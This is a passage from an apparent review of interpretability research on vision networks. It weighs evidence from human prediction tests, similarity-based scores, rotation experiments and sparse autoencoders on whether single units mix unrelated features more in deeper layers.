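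A unit can mix two things and still do well on this test. The invented cat-and-car unit, for example, has cat faces in 48% of its strongest patches. If the new image shows a cat, a person needs only one cat among the nine examples to recognize the match, and the chance that nine random examples include no cat is about 0.3%. The test measures whether a unit's strongest images are predictable, so it would detect a unit that responds to a dozen unrelated things much more readily than one that responds to two.

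The test also covers mainly extreme responses. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it for two ResNets with new images from the 99th percentile of each unit's activity instead of the very top, people's accuracy fell sharply. Units that people understood well in the easy version were not reliably clear to them in the harder ones. If late units respond to unrelated things mostly at moderate strength, the easy version would miss that mixing.

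People can also succeed by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which contain almost no information about what the unit detects. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. They could see, for instance, that one of the two images they were choosing between resembled the barely activating examples, and pick the other. Relative to these baselines, the transformer's units were slightly easier to predict than ResNet-50's, the reverse of the two models' original order. The baseline may also differ between layers, which this experiment did not measure.

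Late layers are the most likely to benefit from elimination. If a unit detects fish scales, its strongest images all show fish and its weakest show other things, so a person can sort the new images by subject without noticing the scales. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reduced this problem by choosing weak examples from the same categories as the strong ones or closely related categories. The study tested 80 units from 43 layers of ResNet-50 and 80 from 11 layers of VGG-16.

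| Network | Average accuracy for single units | Correlation of accuracy with depth |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 0.09 |
| VGG-16 | 77.1% | 0.24 |

Neither correlation was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. With 80 units, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with true values from about −0.13 to 0.30, so the experiment could have missed a modest trend in ResNet-50. A strong fall in predictability with depth is unlikely in either network. The researchers say the control was only partly successful, and any remaining help from subject matter would tend to make late units look more predictable than they are.

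These results fit poorly with the idea that late layers are full of units that respond to many unrelated things, but they are compatible with an increase in the number of units that respond to two or three.

### Replacing people with a measure of image similarity

Human tests are too expensive to cover whole networks. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore automated the same task and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Its Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge image similarity as people do. For each new image, the method subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating examples from the average similarity to the strongly activating ones. The estimated probability of a correct choice rises with the amount by which the correct image's result exceeds the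 other's. The unit's score is the average probability over 20 such tasks.

For units that people had already judged, the machine and human scores correlated at 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. The researchers also used the machine score to pick 42 units that should be very easy and 42 that should be very hard in each of two networks. New participants did much better on the easy units.

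The machine score averages similarity over all the examples, so it is more sensitive to mixing than a person who looks for one matching example. Suppose two cat faces have a similarity of 0.6 and any other pair of images has 0.2. For a pure cat unit, a new cat image has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.2 to the weak ones, an advantage of 0.4. If half the strong examples are cars, the average similarity to them drops to 0.4 and the advantage to 0.2. But the score would drop just as much if that half showed cats in a pose that DreamSim rated as equally dissimilar, so it penalizes variety of any kind.

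The average score starts high, falls over the first fifth of the network, rises steadily through most of the rest, and falls again in the last tenth. The high start fits the view that early layers mix little, and the long rise fits the view that units become more interpretable with depth. The final drop could reflect mixing near the output, but the researchers don't establish its cause. The ratings of CLIP-Dissect's labels also started high and dipped before recovering, though the low point came later.

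The correlation of 0.85 between depth and score for convolutional and linear layers can make the trend look stronger than it is, because it was calculated from the averages of 30 groups of layers, which hides most of the variation among layers at the same depth. The models also include transformers, not just convolutional networks. Wider layers also tended to score higher, and convolutional networks usually get wider with depth, so some of the rise could come from width. Superposition would predict this if wider layers have less need to make features share units. Zimmermann and colleagues note that width and depth can be confounded but don't separate their effects.

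A unit can score highly even if it detects something simple. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, its average score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the images, with the largest gains in late layers, and then declined as accuracy improved. They suspect the network first learns simple detectors of colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognize. If so, late units become more useful and less predictable as training continues.

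The accuracy of the similarity measure may change with depth. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested an older measure, LPIPS, on the same human data for ResNet-50. It matched people's choices fairly well in the first two groups of layers and less well in the last two, so they limited most of their further analysis to an early layer. DreamSim agrees with people much better overall, but its correlation of 0.80 pools units from different depths, so it could hide a similar decline. An error that grew with depth, unlike a constant one, would change the shape of the curve.

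### Different tests of the same word

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists several criteria researchers use to call a unit monosemantic, including responding to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detecting one concept, having a short description, playing a single causal role, and being hard to split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The prediction tests mostly concern coherence, while PURE and the channel-splitting method concern division into parts. The Polysemanticity Index combines coherence with ease of description.

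None of these studies counts unrelated responses in both early and late layers by a criterion that suits both. A measure for that comparison could be tested on known units. It should flag the cat-and-car unit in mixed4e and unit 44 of conv2d1, which mixes brightness gradients with colour contrast. It should not flag the dog-head unit that responds to either pose, or the complex Gabor units. Class alignment would probably miss the mixing in unit 44, and splitting by inputs would probably wrongly divide the complex Gabor units.

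## Whether single units are the right thing to compare across layers

All the measures so far score one unit at a time. But a layer can represent a feature cleanly as a combination of several units, even when no single unit does.

In an invented example, unit 1 of one layer outputs the amount of red at a position, and unit 2 outputs the amount of curvature. In another layer, unit 1 outputs the red plus half the curvature, and unit 2 outputs the curvature plus half the red. The second layer would score worse on a measure of mixing because both its units respond to two unrelated features. But subtracting half of unit 2's output from unit 1's leaves 0.75 times the red and no curvature. The second layer therefore holds the same two features as the first, and the next layer can recover either with one subtraction.

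A weighted sum of units like this is a direction in the layer's activity. A single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on the others. If features match single units in early layers but combinations of units in late layers, units will look more mixed with depth even if the features themselves are equally selective in every layer. The example also shows that units can look mixed even when a layer has enough units for all its features, whereas superposition assumes it has too few.

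### Why features might line up with units

In a network that only multiplies and adds, nothing favours the units over other directions. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, illustrate this with a two-layer network that computes *W*₂*W*₁*x*. If a matrix *O* rotates the first layer's output, the second layer can undo the rotation:

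*W*₂*O*⁻¹*OW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

In a network without activation functions, a layer's activations can be rotated without changing the output, as long as the next layer's weights undo the rotation, so what any one unit responds to is arbitrary. Real networks apply an activation function, usually the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Because it acts on each unit separately, the units differ from other directions in the layer's activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the units of such a layer a privileged basis. This encourages features to align with units during training, although they often don't.

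*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports this explanation with tests on networks whose activation functions favour directions other than those of the individual units. The networks' activity clustered around the favoured directions rather than around the units.

### Rotating conv5

Earlier evidence suggested that single units were no more meaningful than random directions in a layer's activation space. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared the images that most strongly activate each, first in a network trained on handwritten digits, and both sets looked equally meaningful.

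Bau and colleagues tested the same idea with network dissection, using conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places. They multiplied the layer's output *f*(*x*) by a random 256 × 256 rotation matrix *Q*. Each of the 256 new outputs mixes all the original units, with a typical weight of about 1/16 on each. The rotation loses no information, since multiplying by the transpose of *Q* restores the original output. When they labelled the new outputs as if they were units, they found 80% fewer unique detectors than in the original layer, and partial rotations caused smaller drops.

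To check that a network can still use the rotated activity, Zhou and colleagues also retrained AlexNet's fully connected layers from random weights on either the original or the rotated activity. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original and 51.7% with the rotated activity. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on a larger set of scene categories and on ImageNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

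One of their examples suggests that the 2013 comparison found no difference because it used only the top images. In that example, a rotated direction that matched heads had top images that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best head unit.

The units of conv5 therefore match named concepts much better than typical directions do, but they aren't necessarily the best directions in the layer. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction is usually about 86 degrees or more from any particular unit, and equally far from any particular clean feature that lies between units. To find such features, researchers have to learn directions from data.

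The experiment also doesn't show how alignment changes with depth, because Bau and colleagues rotated only conv5. If rotation caused a similar drop in every layer, that would suggest that alignment stays roughly constant, making comparisons of units across layers more trustworthy. Later repeats of the test have compared activation functions rather than depths.

### When the activation function is missing

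*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units, as in AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each residual block, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also has no activation function at that point, rotation increased the number of interpretable units.

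The two networks without the activation function also had far fewer units that matched a concept. Yet the modified ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of images correctly, so its layers must hold plenty of information about objects. A low count of detectors can therefore depend on where in a block a researcher records activity. This can't explain the trends within AlexNet or VGG-16, where a ReLU follows every convolutional layer, but it makes comparisons between architectures less reliable.

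Zhou and colleagues suspect that a similar effect causes the sharp drop in detectors with batch normalization. They suggest that batch normalization lets the network rotate a layer's axes more easily during training. If they are right, many of the missing features may still be in the layer but no longer line up with its units.

### Rotating and matching units at several depths

Brown and colleagues tested several depths, but they measured accuracy instead of selectivity. They took a small network that classified 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, rotated one layer's output before the ReLU, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. Accuracy fell significantly, and fell more when the rotated layer was deeper.

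Zhou and colleagues lost almost no accuracy because they rotated conv5's output after the ReLU. Brown and colleagues rotated before it, so the ReLU zeroed the values that the rotation had made negative, and later layers couldn't recover them. Rotating deeper layers reduced accuracy more, perhaps because the choice of axes matters more there, or because fewer later layers could be retrained to compensate for the damage.

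Another test is whether two networks with different random starting weights develop corresponding units. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models* describes connecting the first part of one network to the later part of another. If the connection can only reorder and rescale units, the combined network works well only if most units have a counterpart. In a network with four convolutional layers, this restricted connection reduced accuracy by less than 10% at all but one layer. A connection that could mix units freely reduced it hardly at all. With the restricted connection, the drop in accuracy grew up to the third layer and shrank at the fourth, so the correspondence between units did not decline steadily with depth.

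### The best unit and the best combination

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared single units with learned directions in all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each Broden concept, they found the best unit in each layer and also trained a weighted combination of all the layer's units. They tested how well each approach could outline the concept, for 682 concepts, and decide whether an image contained it, for 1,189. They scored both tasks on held-out images.

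| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining: concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best unit | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Deciding: concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best unit | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |
| Outlining: concepts for which a unit's weight correlated with its own score | 47% | 69% | 81% | 79% | 82% |

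In every layer, combinations of units matched most concepts at least as well as single units did. In conv1 these concepts included colours, some of which combinations matched up to four times as well as any single unit. So even simple properties don't always have their own unit in early layers.

The first row seems to show that late units align better with concepts, but the second row has no such trend. Fong and Vedaldi traced the combinations' failures mostly to concepts with few training examples and to objects that fill less than 1% of the image. Small objects are especially hard to outline in later layers, where the activation maps are coarse, so the fall in the first row may come partly from the training procedure.

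The last row suggests that combinations in later layers rely more on units that also match the concept individually. Some of this rise comes from layer width. To be significant at the 1% level, a correlation has to reach about 0.32 across the 64 units in conv1 of their AlexNet, but only 0.16 across the 256 units in conv5.

These results give little evidence that alignment with Broden's concepts gets worse with depth in AlexNet. They are less informative about edges and curves, which Broden doesn't label.

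In conv5 of AlexNets trained without human labels, combining units improved performance five- to sixfold, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels. Poor alignment between concepts and single units may therefore partly explain why Zhou and colleagues found few object detectors in networks trained without labels.

Klindt and colleagues looked for directions without using a list of concepts. In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, they grouped images that produced similar activity and took the centre of each group as a direction. The top five images for these directions resembled one another more than the top images for single units did. The result was the same with 128, 256 or 512 groups in a layer of 256 units.

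But they found a similar gap in untrained networks, so the gap isn't good evidence that training stored features between units. Some of the gap may come from the method, since a direction that starts from a group of images with similar activity is likely to have similar top images.

### Sparse autoencoders in InceptionV1's early layers

A sparse autoencoder also learns directions without a list of concepts. It takes the outputs *x* of all the units at one position and rewrites them as a sum of a few features:

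*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction the autoencoder learned, each *f* is the strength of that feature at this position, and *b* is a constant. Training minimizes the error of the rewritten version plus a penalty, which is λ times the total strength of the features. The penalty keeps most strengths at zero.

Gorton used ImageNet photographs to train one autoencoder for each of InceptionV1's first five layers. For each feature, Gorton looked at an optimized image and at images that activated the feature at ten different levels, not just the strongest.

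In mixed3b, the features included curve detectors that the Circuits team had not found. None of the known curve units responds strongly to curves at certain orientations. When Gorton tested the layer with drawings of curves at many orientations and radii, some of the new features responded most strongly at those orientations. The layer therefore represents these curves through combinations of units.

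The autoencoders also split several units into simpler parts, including unit 44 of conv2d1 and a double curve detector, unit 359 of mixed3b, both described earlier. They also split unit 376 of mixed3b, which responds to boundaries, more strongly when there is fur on one side. This unit contributes to one feature for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur.

These examples weaken the claim that early layers are free of mixing. The missing curve detectors matter most, because the unit-by-unit survey missed them even though curve detectors are the best-studied family of units in the network. If a unit contributes a little to several such features, a researcher who looks mainly at its strongest responses could easily conclude that it responds to only one feature.

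But a unit that splits into several features doesn't always mix unrelated things. Boundaries and furry boundaries are closely related, and an autoencoder with eight features for every unit has to divide some units more finely than a person would. Gorton believes that the examples reflect a general trend, but doesn't count how many units in each layer split into unrelated features. The examples show that some units in early layers mix unrelated features, but not whether this is as common as in late layers.

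Gorton's first autoencoders for mixed3a and mixed3b covered only one branch of each layer, on the assumption that features stay within a branch. A later autoencoder for all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread over several branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 × 5 branch. In preliminary tests, mixed4e looked similar, while most features in mixed5b were more spread out. This could mean that features near the output are spread over more units, but a feature can also be spread over many units within one branch.

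### The middle layers

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, continued the work in layers mixed4a to mixed4e, which include the cat-and-car unit and the car feature that stops having its own unit. Bozoukov's autoencoders keep the 32 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty.

The features become more specific with depth. Those concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch of mixed4a respond to complex geometric shapes, and those in mixed4b respond to animals in particular poses or parts of the image. Mixed4c has both pose features and more general animal features. In mixed4d and mixed4e, many features respond to particular species or breeds. Colour features also appear in mixed4d, mostly in the 1 × 1 branch.

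Bozoukov also traced a circuit across three layers. Features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which then feeds features for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs in mixed4d. Olah and colleagues had found a similar arrangement for left- and right-facing heads by studying single units.

The shift from simple shapes to animals appears in learned directions as well as in units, so the way features line up with units probably didn't create it. It is harder to say whether mixing rises with depth, because Bozoukov gives examples for each layer but no full classification, and doesn't measure how many units share each feature.

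### How the settings affect the features

The number and kind of features an autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary (the set of directions it can use) and on how sparse its output has to be. Gorton and Bozoukov chose different settings for different layers.

| Layer | Features per unit | Control on sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 2 | λ = 0.0000001 |
| conv2d1, conv2d2 | 4 | λ = 0.000005 |
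| mixed3a, mixed3b (one branch each) | 8 | λ = 0.0000035 |
| mixed4a to mixed4e | 16 | 32 features at each position |

The number of features per unit rises with depth because the researchers set it that way, so it can't be evidence that each unit in later layers represents more features. Bozoukov's fixed limit of 32 also prevents comparing how many features are active at once in different layers.

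Gorton's autoencoder split unit 359 into three features, two that each respond to a single curve and one that still responds to both. The double-curve feature looked like a possible error, so Gorton trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties (λ). As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature's maximum strength fell and the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports the idea that the unit combines two separate curve features. It also means that a count of mixed features in this layer would depend on λ.

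A higher penalty doesn't always produce purer features. Suppose red and round are perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1. Representing a red circle with both features adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while a single "red circle" feature that points at the combination adds only √2, or about 1.4. If red things in the training images are often round, a high penalty can favour the combined feature. The two curves of unit 359 presumably appear together less often, so the penalty favours separate features for them.

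Dictionary size raises a similar problem, since a larger dictionary may split a dog-head feature into one feature per breed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), which concerns language models, argues that the method does not find one correct set of features. A fair comparison of layers would need to vary both settings in every layer and check whether the layers' ranking by selectivity stayed the same.

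It would also need a sound measure of how interpretable the features are. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared common measures of autoencoder quality on vision transformers. The measures did not correlate with one another or with a score that the researchers had validated in a user study. They may have the same problem on convolutional networks. Recent work on autoencoders for convolutional networks also often covers a single depth. For example, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studied only the final stage of a ConvNeXt.

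### Do units fall further behind in deep layers?

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) examines whether two networks can represent the same features but distribute them differently over their units. If a unit in one network mixes *n* features equally and a unit in the other responds to only one of them, the two units correlate at 1/√*n*. A unit that mixes cats and cars would correlate at 0.71 with a unit that responds only to cats, and a unit that mixes three features, including cats, would correlate with it at 0.58.

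In a first experiment, pairs of small artificial networks learned to store 64 known features in 32 units. Both networks in a pair stored nearly all the features, yet almost every unit's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. Comparing autoencoder features instead of units greatly improved the match. The match was worse for pairs with only eight units, possibly because those networks stored different features.

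Replacing units with autoencoder features again improved the match in deep layers when the comparison was between ImageNet-trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some of the apparent mixing in late units may therefore arise because the networks distribute largely the same features differently across their units.

The human tests by Colin and colleagues suggest a similar conclusion. Participants judged both single units and directions learned from whole layers, and found the learned directions easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers.

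These two results suggest that alignment gets worse with depth, while Fong and Vedaldi found no clear decline in AlexNet. Fong and Vedaldi, however, tested how well units match concepts people chose in advance, whereas the other two studies compared units with directions learned from the network's own activity. A late unit could be the best available match for "dog" and still be a poor match for the features the layer uses to recognize dogs.
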